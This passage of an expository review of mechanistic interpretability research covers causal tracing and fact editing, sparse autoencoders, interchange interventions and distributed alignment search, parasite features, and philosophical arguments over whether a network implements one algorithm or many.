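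Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether edits work best where tracing locates the fact. They took 652 facts that GPT-J knew and edited each at nine layers. At layer 6, the layer ROME usually edits, edits were slightly less successful for facts that tracing located there (a correlation of −0.13). At most layers, the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to only 94.8 per cent.

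These percentages partly reflect how well ROME works. Its average success was above 96 per cent at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to predict. Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and goals, such as erasing a fact, for which the choice of layer explained much less. Even then, tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points to what the choice of layer explained. It helped most when they edited the model to give the right answer despite noise in the subject, a task that closely resembles the tracing procedure.

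The metaphor was mainly at fault here, because it encouraged the mistaken assumption that a fact can be changed in only one place, like a value that has to be overwritten at its address in a computer's memory. Causal tracing locates activations that carry a fact on one prompt, whereas editing changes weights. Because layers add to a shared residual stream, an edit at one layer can probably override what other layers contribute. Programmers can do this too, by adding an instruction that replaces a value after the program has looked it up.

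Tracing also places the same fact at different layers when the prompt is reworded. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) reports that tracing placed the Eiffel Tower's location at layer 12, 16 or 20, depending on the wording.

Localisation can still be useful. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) measured the correlation across layers between tracing results and editing success in two models that generate text by filling in masked words. It was 0.98 in one model and 0.33 in the other. Even the higher figure doesn't contradict Hase and colleagues, who asked whether tracing predicts editing success for individual facts rather than across layers. *Where Identity Lives* (2026) combined tracing with tests on the weights to choose which layers to change in models that handle images and text. The chosen layers were important for making the models forget particular identities without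 damaging other knowledge. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) argues that such methods work best for factual knowledge in MLP blocks, because circuits made of attention heads shift more as training continues.

### Agents that propose and test explanations

*Understanding AI from the Inside* cites several recent calls for interpretability claims that others can falsify and reproduce. Testing explanations by hand takes a lot of work, so some researchers are trying to automate it. Khan, Kohli and colleagues built a system in which a language model examines a component, proposes an explanation of what it does, and writes and runs code to test that explanation (*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, 2026). If the explanation fails, the model tries another.

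The researchers tested the agents on 84 small transformers that other researchers had trained to follow known programs, such as sorting or counting. They told the agents which components mattered and asked them to explain what each one did, assign it one of five general roles, and work out the network's task. Two language models graded the written answers, and the researchers kept the lower grade.

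| Model running the agent | Role correct | Quality of component descriptions | Task correct | Code that ran without errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% | 80% |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 67% | 0.25 | 25% | 62% |

The role scores are less impressive than they look, because an agent that always chose the most common role would have scored 44 per cent. Descriptions were harder to get right. They were scored 0.5 if partly correct and 1 if correct.

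The stronger models usually proposed explanations that fitted their observations. They failed more often when testing those explanations, because they planned incomplete tests, wrote code that didn't run or never reached a conclusion. Newer models probably make fewer coding errors, but working code doesn't ensure that a test could refute a wrong explanation.

These networks suit the program metaphor because their training forced them to match programs. Khan and colleagues therefore also tested the agents on a circuit that adds three numbers in Llama 3 8B, a model trained on ordinary text. Claude explained eight of the circuit's ten components correctly, while GPT-5.4 explained six correctly and three partly. This result is harder to interpret because researchers had already published an account of the circuit, and an agent might remember it instead of working it out. Khan and colleagues left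 the indirect-object task out of their benchmark for the same reason.

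## Whether networks have variables that can be read and swapped

Khan and colleagues tested agents that started from components other researchers had already picked out. But a component can hold several variables at once, or only part of one. Olah thinks a network, like a program, becomes understandable only after someone divides its memory into variables. He offers one definition of features as the independent units into which a network's activations divide. A car detector and a "car or cat" detector are both functions of the image, but the first could be such a unit, while the second looks like an arbitrary mixture.

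### Neurons whose meaning changes with the dataset

Individual neurons are the simplest candidates for a network's variables. To find out what a neuron stands for, researchers often collect the inputs that activate it most and look for what they share. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) tried this on the language model BERT and found that the same neuron seemed to stand for different things depending on which collection of text they used.

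The sentences that most strongly activated neuron 221 in the last layer differed between text collections. In text from the question-and-answer site Quora, they were questions about the meaning of songs. In a set of Wikipedia passages, they began with dates, such as "On 15 September 1940". In a collection of novels, they described people taking things out of a pocket, a coat or a briefcase. Someone with only one of these collections could easily have given the neuron a confident but wrong label.

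For 80 per cent of the BERT neurons they checked, two annotators both found a pattern in the ten sentences that activated the neuron most, compared with 14 per cent of random sets of ten sentences. A neuron had 2.5 different patterns on average across the study's four collections of sentences. But the annotators also found patterns for 82 per cent of random directions, which are arbitrary weighted combinations of neurons. This is probably because BERT gives similar sentences similar activations, and each collection occupies its own region of the activation space. The sentences furthest along any direction therefore tend to be close together and resemble each other, even if the direction has no meaning.

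Bolukbasi and colleagues also found directions along which particular words became steadily more common in more than one dataset, so some directions keep a meaning across datasets. But a pattern in the top examples isn't enough to show that a direction is one of these.

### Three features in two neurons

Superposition may explain why single neurons often respond to unrelated things. Suppose a layer has two neurons but must store three features. It can give them directions 120° apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). To read a feature, the next layer takes the dot product of the activation with that feature's direction and applies ReLU.

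If only the first feature is present, the dot products are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. ReLU sets the negative numbers to zero, so the next layer reads all three features correctly. If the first two are present, the activation is (0.5, 0.87), and each reads as 0.5, half its true strength. If all three are present, they cancel out and the next layer reads each as zero.

Neither neuron represents a single feature here. The second neuron, for example, goes up with the second feature and down with the third. Each feature still has its own direction, but the features are less independent than variables in an ordinary program, where setting one variable doesn't change what the program reads from another.

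This arrangement works well only if the features rarely occur together. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied an even smaller case, with two features and one dimension. A network can drop either feature, or it can store them as opposite directions and lose the ability to represent both at once. The solution with the lowest error depends on how rare and important the features are. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) notes that a network may leave some features out even when it stores more features than it has dimensions.

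### Sparse autoencoders

If an activation is the sum of a few directions from a long list, it may be possible to recover the list. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train on another network's activations for this purpose. It turns an activation x into a longer list of strengths, z, most of which are zero. It then adds up the matching directions, weighted by their strengths, to get an approximation, x̂. The standard version minimises

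‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

where the first term is the squared error and ‖z‖₁ is the sum of the strengths. A larger λ leaves fewer features active. For one layer of Gemma 2 2B, a typical autoencoder has 73,728 candidate features for an activation of 2,304 numbers.

Early work with sparse autoencoders found features for DNA sequences and legal language in small transformers, and researchers later applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4. Anthropic's researchers used a related method to trace addition in Claude. Suppressing the features they found changed the sums in roughly the expected ways, which is better evidence of what the features do than a plausible label.

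Other interventions have been less successful. *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages* (2024) found that changing features that looked meaningful did not have the intended effects, although a modified training objective helped. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, compared ways of locating variables in language models and found that sparse autoencoder features were no better than single neurons.

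Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, 2026) tested sparse autoencoders on artificial activations whose true features they knew. The features were 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, and each activation combined about 20 of them. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, four types of autoencoder each explained about 71 per cent of the variance. But three types recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true features, almost all common ones. The fourth, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of features active, recovered 43 per cent. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 per cent and the other three recovered almost none. Sparse autoencoders can therefore find the true features under the right conditions, but reconstructing the activations well doesn't show that they have found them.

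They also trained autoencoders on real language models while fixing some parts at random values, or keeping them close to random.

| Measure | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Automated score for how interpretable the features are | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Matching single features to known concepts | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Making precise edits to the model's answers | 0.72 | 0.73 |

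These results are stronger evidence against the measures than against the features. The partly random versions may also have learned more than their name suggests. The one that reconstructed nearly as well as a fully trained autoencoder let each direction move as long as its cosine similarity to its random start stayed at 0.8 or higher. Within that limit, a direction can reach a similarity of 0.6 to a feature at right angles to its start, whereas two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. But good scores clearly aren't enough to establish that an autoencoder has found a network's variables, and some laboratories had already scaled back their work on the method.

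### Swapping a variable between two runs

Another approach starts from a proposed algorithm and checks whether the network has the algorithm's variables. An interchange intervention is activation patching applied to one supposed variable. Researchers run the network on one input (the base) but set the variable to the value it takes on another input (the source), and they make the same swap in the algorithm. The network passes the test if its output matches the algorithm's, and its interchange intervention accuracy is the share of tests it passes. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if the two respond the same way to all matching interventions.

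Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate this with a tiny network that computes AND, with 1 for true and 0 for false. It has two hidden neurons:

- h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂
- h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

The network outputs "true" if h₁ + h₂ is greater than 1.8, which happens only when both inputs are 1. Suppose h₁ stands for the first input and h₂ for the second. Take (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source. Swapping in the source's first input should give the base two true inputs, so the algorithm's output is "true". But the source's h₁ is 0.60 and the base's h₂ is 0.94, which add up to 1.54, so the network outputs "false".

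The network has both variables, but its weights rotate the inputs by 20°, so each neuron holds a mix of the two. If researchers undo the rotation, make the swap and rotate back, the neurons' values become 0.60 and 1.28. These add up to 1.88, and the network answers "true". With this alignment, the network passes every test.

### Searching for the right rotation

Nobody could guess the right rotation for a layer with thousands of neurons, so Geiger and colleagues developed distributed alignment search, which finds one by gradient descent. The search keeps the network's weights fixed and adjusts only the rotation, over many pairs of inputs, until the network's outputs after a swap match the algorithm's predictions as often as possible. The rotation is an example of an alignment map, a function that specifies which part of the activations stands for which variable. The method also sets aside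 some dimensions for activity that doesn't matter to the algorithm, as Grant, Han and colleagues explain in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025).

Geiger and colleagues trained small networks to judge whether two pairs of objects are both equal or both unequal. The answer is "true" for (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D), but "false" for (A, B, C, C), where only the second pair is equal. The obvious algorithm checks each pair and then compares the results. Distributed alignment search found variables for the two checks with an accuracy of up to 100 per cent. A search over groups of neurons reached only 60 per cent, and the closest whole-neuron match to the learned rotation reached 73 per cent. The variable for "the first pair is equal" didn't contain the identity of the first object. This is good evidence that the network computed an abstract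 relation, as a program would.

In another experiment, they fine-tuned BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another when the two differ by a single word, such as "taxi" and "car". A variable for whether one word implies the other scored 100 per cent, but the researchers could split it almost perfectly into two parts, one for the identity of each word. BERT had apparently stored the two words rather than the relation between them, so a variable can score perfectly even when the description of what it holds is wrong.

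Geiger and colleagues also ran the search on networks with random weights, which did no better than chance on the equality task. In small networks, no rotation made the swaps produce the right answers more often than chance. In networks whose hidden layers were orders of magnitude larger than their inputs, the search had some success, because layers that large contain a lot of accidental structure for it to exploit.

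### A swap through an unused pathway

Distributed alignment search did best at locating variables in Mueller and colleagues' benchmark. But Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, had shown that swapping values along a direction can succeed even when the network doesn't normally use that direction. In their simplest example, a network takes a number x, stores it as h = (x, 0, x) and outputs 2h₂ + h₃. Only h₃ passes x on to the output, because the first neuron, h₁, holds x but doesn't affect the output, and the second, h₂, could change the output but is always zero.

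If the base is 1 and the source is 5, swapping h₃ changes the output from 1 to 5, as it should. Swapping along the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂ also changes the output to 5. The source is 4 higher than the base on h₁ and the same on h₂, so this swap adds half the difference, 2, to each. The activation becomes (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2×2 + 1 = 5.

MLP blocks have many dimensions in which this can happen. Each block in GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons but outputs only 768 numbers, so changes along at least 2,304 dimensions have no effect on its output. Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search to look for the position signal in GPT-2's indirect-object circuit, which determines which name the name movers avoid. They searched the residual stream and an MLP block that seemed to contribute little to the task. They then repeated each swap without the disconnected part of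 the direction. In the MLP block, this is the part that can't affect the block's output, and in the residual stream, it is the part that the name movers can't read.

| What the researchers swapped | Fall in the right name's lead | Answers changed to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP block | −8% | 0% |
| Direction found in the MLP block | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same direction, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
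| Direction found in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same direction, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Swapping the direction in the MLP block had a large effect on the lead, although swapping the whole block had almost none. Most of the direction's effect depended on a part of it that can't influence the output by itself. The direction in the residual stream passed the same check. Makelov and colleagues also showed that editing a fact can work through a dormant pathway, which may explain why Hase and colleagues could edit facts at layers where tracing had not located them.

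Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, defended distributed alignment search by pointing out that h₃, the genuine variable in the small example, also fails the check. Raising h₃ by 2 and lowering h₂ by 1 leaves the output unchanged, so the h₃ direction also has a disconnected part. Without that part, the swap from 1 to 5 gives only 1.8, or 20 per cent of the full effect. Makelov and colleagues had already conceded that the distinction is artificial in this example, because rotating the hidden layer exchanges the roles of the directions. The distinction is less arbitrary in GPT-2, because such a rotation would have to mix the neurons of an MLP block with the residual stream.

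Wu and colleagues also thought the GPT-2 result showed a failed search rather than an illusion, since the swap changed only 4.2 per cent of answers. The right name's lead over the wrong one can fall by half without any meaningful effect, for example when the right name's probability goes from 50.5 to 50.25 per cent. Makelov and colleagues had defended their measure by arguing that several components often share a signal, so three that each remove half the lead could together change the answer.

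This reply weakens the check more than it weakens the original concern. The search scores a direction only on whether a swap produces the right output, so it doesn't favor pathways that the network normally uses.

### Parasite features

Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) show in *Parasite Features* that the same thing can happen without a disconnected or dormant direction. It requires only one direction that separates inputs by some property and another that steers the output. An alignment map can join the two directions even if the network never does, and Sutter and colleagues call the result a parasite feature.

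Their example is a false rule of English, in which masculine subjects take "is" and feminine subjects take "are". They imagine adding a neuron to an ordinary language model. The neuron is −1 for masculine subjects and +1 for feminine ones, but it has no outgoing connections, so the model behaves as before and gender still has no influence on the verb.

In a made-up example, the model's activation is (gender neuron, number direction), and the model outputs "is" when the second value is negative and "are" when it is positive. "The man next to the counter" gives (−1, −1) and "The woman next to the counter" gives (1, −1), so the model continues both with "is". The swap uses the man as the base and the woman as the source, along the direction halfway between the two axes. Because the gender values differ by 2, the swap adds 1 to each of the base's values, giving (0, 0), on the border between "is"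 and "are". A map that can stretch the space as well as rotate it can instead add 2 to each value, giving (1, 1). The model then outputs "are", as the false rule predicts.

Sutter and colleagues proved that a linear map of this kind exists whenever the two groups of inputs are far enough apart relative to the variation within each group. Under stricter conditions, a rotation is enough. More flexible maps make the problem worse, and an unrestricted map can match any network to any algorithm.

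Sutter and colleagues also found parasite features in real models, which have no such added neuron. They used a map that applies a rotation and then stretches only two dimensions. In Qwen2-1.5B, swapping the subject's gender with this map multiplied the odds of the verb form predicted by the false rule by about 17 at the best layer, while a rotation alone multiplied them by about 8. In GPT-2 Medium, both kinds of map reached about 12, so ordinary distributed alignment search, which uses only a rotation, may find parasite features too.

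Nobody would believe that gender controls verb number, so the addition experiment is more worrying. Llama 3.1 8B gets 99.1 per cent of two-digit sums right, and Mueller and colleagues' benchmark proposes that such a model has a variable for whether to carry a 1. The sum 27 + 64 needs a carry and 18 + 11 doesn't, so swapping the variable from the second sum into the first should change 91 to 81. Rotations had failed to find this variable. The slightly more flexible map found one that seemed to work, but Sutter and colleagues' further checks suggest that it was a parasite:

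- They removed the two dimensions that the map used. The model still got 98.8 per cent of sums right, compared with 99.1 per cent after they removed random dimensions.
- They trained the map to change the answer by some other amount when the carry changed, such as 3 instead of 10. This worked at least 96.6 per cent of the time for every amount from 1 to 9, although no sensible way of adding would use such a variable.
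- They moved activations to many points in the two dimensions and recorded the output at each. The inputs differed along one diagonal, but the output changed along the other.

The small drop after removal is weak evidence by itself, because networks can compensate for missing parts. The second check is the most convincing, because it shows the original success would have been likely whether or not Llama had a carry variable. Sutter and colleagues also applied the third check to real subject-verb agreement in Pythia-1B, where singular and plural subjects already lay in the regions that produced singular and plural verbs, as they should if the model uses the variable.

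Llama may still have a carry variable, represented in a way that no linear map can capture. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that non-linear methods were substantially better at locating variables in a competition based on Mueller and colleagues' benchmark. But the competition scored methods on whether swaps changed the model's behaviour as expected, and parasite features can pass that test.

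## Whether a network implements one algorithm or many

The examples in *Parasite Features* showed that a flexible alignment map can make a network seem to follow a false rule of grammar. If false rules can pass the test, several rival algorithms might pass it on the same network, and researchers would have no obvious reason to call one of them the network's algorithm. Two philosophers raised the same problem around 1990, when they argued that even a rock or a wall runs every program.

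### Putnam's rock and Searle's wall

In his 1988 book *Representation and Reality*, Hilary Putnam argued against the view that having a mind is a matter of running the right program. His argument used finite-state automata, which are idealised computers with a fixed list of states and a rule for which state comes next. Suppose an automaton alternates between states A and B, going through A, B, A, B, A, B, A over seven minutes.

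According to Putnam, a rock does this too. Its exact physical state never repeats, because radiation and gravity from its surroundings keep changing it. Call the physical states it passes through in the first minute s₁, those in the second minute s₂, and so on up to s₇. Now define "A" as being in s₁, s₃, s₅ or s₇, and "B" as being in s₂, s₄ or s₆. Under these definitions, the rock goes through A, B, A, B, A, B, A. The same method works for any automaton that takes no input. John Searle argued less formally that the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules matched the program's structure.

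If they were right, it would be true but uninformative that a network runs a particular algorithm, since everything else runs it too.

In *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, Chalmers (1996) objected that Putnam had described only what the rock did, whereas a program also determines what would happen in other circumstances. The rock might have entered a state that counts as neither A nor B if the sun had warmed it at 12:03. The automaton might also have states C and D that don't come up during those seven minutes, and nothing in the rock corresponds to them. Chalmers therefore required that a system in any state that stands for A, however it got there, go on to a state that stands for whatever follows A. He didn't object that Putnam's definitions are unnatural, because he saw no objective line between natural and unnatural states.

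Bishop's rejoinder, *Counterfactuals cannot count* (2002), defended only the weaker claim that every open system matches an automaton's sequence of states over a limited time. This may matter for theories of mind, but a match with one run does little to show what a network would do with a different input.

Chalmers also showed that his requirement was too weak. Suppose one part of an object reliably steps through a series of states, like a clock, and another part stays wherever someone sets it, like a dial. With the dial at 1, the clock's states can stand for the automaton's run from A. With the dial at 2, they can stand for its run from C, and so on until every state is covered. All the transitions are now reliable, including those that never happen, so by his requirement the object implements every automaton that takes no input. He eventually solved this by using automata whose states have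 several components, like the cells of a computer's memory. A system that implements one needs a separate physical part for each component, and these parts must affect each other as the automaton's rules require.

Interchange interventions seem like a good way to test whether a network implements one algorithm or many, because researchers change one part of the network and check whether the effects match those of the corresponding change in the algorithm. In a small enough network, they can also count how many algorithms pass this test.

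### Counting the explanations of a small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They then searched the network using two common research strategies.

The circuit-first search tested every possible circuit and kept those that computed XOR perfectly with the rest of the network removed. It then looked for every way to read each circuit's neurons as logic gates, so that each gate's value followed from the gates before it. It found 85 perfect circuits, with an average of about 536 readings each.

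The same neurons can have two readings that both fit every input. Suppose a network computes the XOR of two inputs, a and b, each 0 or 1, using one neuron that equals a + b and another that equals 2 − a − b. If exactly one input is 1, both neurons equal 1. If the inputs are equal, one neuron equals 2 and the other 0. Researchers who count any value above 0 as "true" will read the neurons as "at least one input is 1" and "at least one input is 0", and XOR is true when both of these are true. Researchers who count only 2 as "true" will read them as "both inputs are 1" and "both inputs are 0", and XOR is true when neither of these is true.

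In the algorithm-first search, Méloux and colleagues started from two different algorithms for XOR and looked for groups of neurons that could represent their intermediate steps. They tested each candidate by swapping activations between inputs. They found 159 ways to map the algorithms onto the network that passed every test, including at least one for each algorithm. The two searches together produced 45,702 explanations of a network with six hidden neurons.

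This total exaggerates the problem. Méloux and colleagues counted the same algorithm in two places as two conflicting explanations, although a network may run it in both. XOR also has only four inputs, apart from added noise, so a wrong explanation has few chances to fail. Still, two different algorithms passed every swap on the same network, which is direct evidence against the assumption that there is always one algorithm to recover.

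As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the algorithm-first search. Networks trained on several logic gates at once had somewhat fewer explanations, but the effect levelled off at about four gates.

Méloux and colleagues couldn't search a realistic network completely, but they trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s and searched its last few layers. Those layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits, so any working circuit in the earlier layers could continue in at least that many ways. Large language models may have fewer rival explanations because their inputs are far more varied, but nobody has shown this.

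### Mapping any network to any algorithm

In these searches, each variable had to correspond to a group of whole neurons. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the alignment map can be any reversible function. They proved that any network that solves a task can then be mapped to any algorithm that solves the same task, so that every swap gives the result the algorithm predicts. The proof relies on five assumptions:

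- The possible inputs can be put in a numbered list, as texts and digital images can.
- No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer.
- In every layer, there are activations that lead to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons and layers to fit the algorithm's steps in order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network gives the right answer for every input.

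These are fairly mild. Sutter and colleagues proved that, if one ignores rounding, transformers with random starting weights almost certainly satisfy even the second, which may look demanding.

The proof works because a layer's activations identify the input, so one can look up the value any algorithm's variable would have for that input. Suppose inputs P and Q produce activations p and q. The map can rewrite p as the pair (P, P) and q as (Q, Q). The first entry serves as the algorithm's variable and the second holds everything else, but either entry alone identifies the whole input.

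Swapping the variable from Q into P gives (Q, P), a pair that no input produces. The map has to turn this pair back into activations before the network can continue, but nothing determines which activations those should be. If the algorithm outputs "yes" after the swap, whoever builds the map can assign the pair to any unused activations that make the network output "yes", and there are always enough of them. The network's output then matches the algorithm's only because the builder worked out the algorithm's output in advance.

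Putnam also chose his definitions to fit a sequence he already knew. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) treats the theorem as a stronger version of Putnam's argument, because it applies even to accounts like Chalmers's that require the right causal relations between parts.

Sutter and colleagues also trained maps, using reversible neural networks, because proving that a map exists doesn't show that anyone can find it. They began with the equality task from the original tests of distributed alignment search. In this task, a small network compares two pairs of objects. Linear maps found the variables for the two equality checks in the earlier layers but did much worse in the third. Non-linear maps worked almost perfectly in all three, so the kind of map affected where the network seemed to store the variables. The most complex maps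 reached more than 80 per cent accuracy even on a network with random weights.

The next experiment used the indirect-object task and Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The algorithm tested has a single variable, which records whether the person giving something is the first or the second person named. Only the models with 160 million and 410 million parameters had learned the task, but non-linear maps reached perfect accuracy on untrained models of every size. An untrained model has no method for finding indirect objects, so the method must have come from the map.

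One algorithm for the equality task, which copies the first object and then works out the answer in a single step, was harder to fit. Its accuracy stayed at about 50 per cent with every kind of map, probably because the maps were too small. Geiger and colleagues conclude from the experiments that such maps are strikingly hard to find, but this is true only of that algorithm.

### Allowing only simple maps

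One reply, which has some experimental support, is to allow only linear maps, such as rotations. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, the most complex map was almost perfect from the start of training, while the accuracy of linear maps rose roughly in step with the model's performance. Success with a linear map therefore seems to depend on what the model has learned. Linear maps also suit the architecture, because attention heads and MLP blocks start by taking weighted sums of the residual stream and can easily use information stored along a direction.

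On this view, "the algorithm" means an algorithm whose variables lie along directions in the network's activations, and researchers should state this assumption when they report a result. Sutter and colleagues share the intuition that the linear maps are more trustworthy here, but say they can't justify it formally.

Some networks don't fit the assumption. In 2024, Róbert Csordás and colleagues studied small recurrent networks that had learned to repeat sequences of symbols. These networks stored a symbol's identity as the direction of a vector and its position in the sequence as the vector's size. If the same symbol came up twice, both copies lay along the same line, so no rotation could separate them. Geiger and colleagues knew of no variable stored non-linearly in a large pretrained language model, but most researchers have looked with linear methods, which would miss such a variable.

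Simple maps also don't guarantee a single explanation. Méloux and colleagues didn't allow rotations, yet nearly all their networks still had several explanations. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) adds that even if a network and an algorithm agree under all matching interventions, that agreement may not determine where the network represents each variable.

### Testing on new inputs

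The maps for the indirect-object task had low accuracy when Sutter and colleagues tested them on sentences with names that weren't in the training data. A variable that records the order of the names should work for any names, so the maps had probably memorised something about the names they were trained on.

This suggests a different standard, under which a description counts as "the algorithm" if it still makes correct predictions about inputs that nobody used to find it. This standard rules out memorised maps but allows non-linear variables.

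Geiger and colleagues defend this standard by arguing that researchers almost never want to explain a network's behaviour on only a fixed list of inputs. They compare the equality networks to a child who can judge whether a pair of shapes and a pair of faces show the same relation. A child who checks each pair and then compares the results should also succeed with arrows, as long as they can tell up from down. If the child fails, we would conclude that they had learned something narrower. Some evidence suggests that language models can be studied in this way. In 2025, Jing Huang and colleagues reported that variables located with linear maps helped predict how a model would do on variants of a task, such as judging whether a price lies between two others after a change of currency.

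But how much passing such a test shows depends on which inputs are held out. The maps that failed on new names had worked on new sentences with familiar names, so researchers who held out only sentences would have missed the problem. The test also can't be applied to XOR, because there are no further inputs to try.

### Choosing by purpose

Geiger and colleagues also accept that a network can implement many algorithms at once. In their account, a network implements an algorithm if one can re-describe the network's variables so that the network and the algorithm respond in the same way to matching interventions. Which re-descriptions to allow depends on what the explanation is for.

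They illustrate this with an imaginary system that solves the equality task using two internal parts. One part records whether the first pair matches. The other computes the final answer directly from all four objects. Neither part records whether the second pair matches, but together they determine it, because the second pair matches exactly when the two parts have the same value. Re-described this way, the system implements the algorithm that checks each pair separately.

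The interventions are awkward, however, because to change only whether the first pair matches, researchers have to fix the value of one part and rewire the other so that it responds only to the second pair. Many people would say the system doesn't really check the pairs separately. Geiger and colleagues think this reaction is about which explanations are good rather than which are true. The re-description would be good enough for someone who only wants to control the system's answers. A description closer to the system's actual parts is probably better for predicting what it will do with new kinds of object.

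Some sciences routinely accept several descriptions of the same system. Méloux and colleagues give the example of classical mechanics, which has Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions that assume different basic entities but make identical predictions. Two descriptions can also differ only in their level of detail. The Clock and the Pizza may count as two algorithms in a detailed description of modular addition but as one in a coarser description.

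"The algorithm" could mean the most useful one for a stated purpose, in which case researchers with different purposes could both be right. But the choice between explanations matters when they lead to different actions. Suppose two explanations place the same variable in different neurons, and an engineer wants to disable it. The engineer's purpose doesn't determine which neurons to change, so finding out requires another experiment.

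### Comparing networks without naming an algorithm

Sun and Toneva's test avoids part of the problem, because it compares two networks without naming an algorithm. They tried it on the sorting and counting procedures and on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 and Pythia models with up to about 3 billion parameters. Other researchers had already found that the two families use different circuits for this task.

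For each model, Sun and Toneva made ten variants by changing components outside its known circuit, then compared activations on 200 sentences. A score near 1 means the activations don't distinguish one model's variants from another's. Scores averaged 0.73 within one model family and 0.92 within the other, but only 0.13 between families. A few pairs from different families scored higher than expected, and Sun and Toneva don't know why.

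If Sun and Toneva's method is reliable, researchers could explain a small model and apply the explanation to a larger one that works in the same way. They could also say clearly what it means for two models to share an algorithm, even where it is unclear which algorithm either one implements. But making the variants requires knowing which components are outside the circuit, and Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits in a network with six hidden neurons. The method also compares activations linearly, so it depends on the same assumption as linear maps. Sun and Toneva say that "same algorithm" has no sensible definition until one chooses a level of detail.

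### Explanations that networks already contain

In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) think there is a correct explanation of a network for researchers to find. A network that handles new inputs well must have picked up regularities in its training data, and they argue that the resulting internal structure already amounts to an explanation of the network's outputs. They call the idealised form of this explanation the "ur-explanation" and argue that it is unique, and that researchers extract it more or less accurately.

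They therefore define faithfulness more strictly than most researchers who study circuits. They count an explanation as faithful if its intermediate steps closely match the network's activations at each layer, not merely if it produces the right output.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definition gives "the algorithm" its strongest meaning, as a fact about the network that researchers can get right or wrong. But the theorem still applies. A step such as "check whether the first pair matches" doesn't specify the values of thousands of activations, so researchers need an alignment map to compare the step with the activations. If they can use any map, the steps of every algorithm will match. The definition therefore needs a rule about which maps count.

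They also rely on a separate conjecture, the "Principle of Explanatory Optimism", which holds that people can understand the algorithms that networks learn when they generalise. They think mechanistic interpretability is hopeless unless this is true. Someone could accept that each network has a single correct explanation and still doubt that people could understand it, since it might be almost as long as the list of weights.

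### What makes one explanation better than another

*Evaluating Explanations*, a companion paper by Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), starts from the dispute over group multiplication. To help researchers choose between rival accounts like those, it lists qualities that philosophers of science have proposed as signs that an explanation is true. The three that Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider most important are that the explanation is simple, that it predicts data nobody had when it was proposed, and that it is hard to vary.

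The last idea comes from the physicist David Deutsch. Ayonrinde and Jaburi score an explanation E as

log(accuracy of E) − complexity of E

where accuracy is the probability that E gives to the observed data. E is hard to vary if no small change to it would improve the score. Suppose, with logarithms in base 2, that an explanation takes 20 bits to write down and gives the data a probability of 2⁻⁵. Its score is −5 − 20 = −25. Adding an exception that takes 8 bits and raises the probability to 2⁻² would lower the score to −30, so the exception isn't worth having. If the exception took only 2 bits, the score would rise to −24, and the original explanation would not have been hard to vary.

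This standard could also help with the theorem if the alignment map counts as part of the explanation. A map that stores the right result for every possible swap is perfectly accurate but extremely long, while a rotation is much shorter. In 2020, Elena Voita and Ivan Titov proposed something similar for probes, which are classifiers that read information from a network's activations. They measured how many bits it took to describe the information with the probe's help, which reduced the advantage of complicated probes. But Sutter and colleagues point out that researchers never agreed on how to weigh a probe's accuracy against its complexity.

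Simplicity can settle some choices, such as how many features a sparse autoencoder should have. Ayonrinde and Jaburi report that scoring autoencoders by total description length, instead of the number of active features, gave a principled way to choose that number and made the explanation unique. But people can measure simplicity by counting parts, by counting bits or by the length of the shortest program that produces the explanation, and these measures can rank explanations differently. Méloux and colleagues found that preferring circuits with fewer parts did not single out one explanation in their networks, and they doubt that anyone should reject a completely different account because it needs one more neuron.

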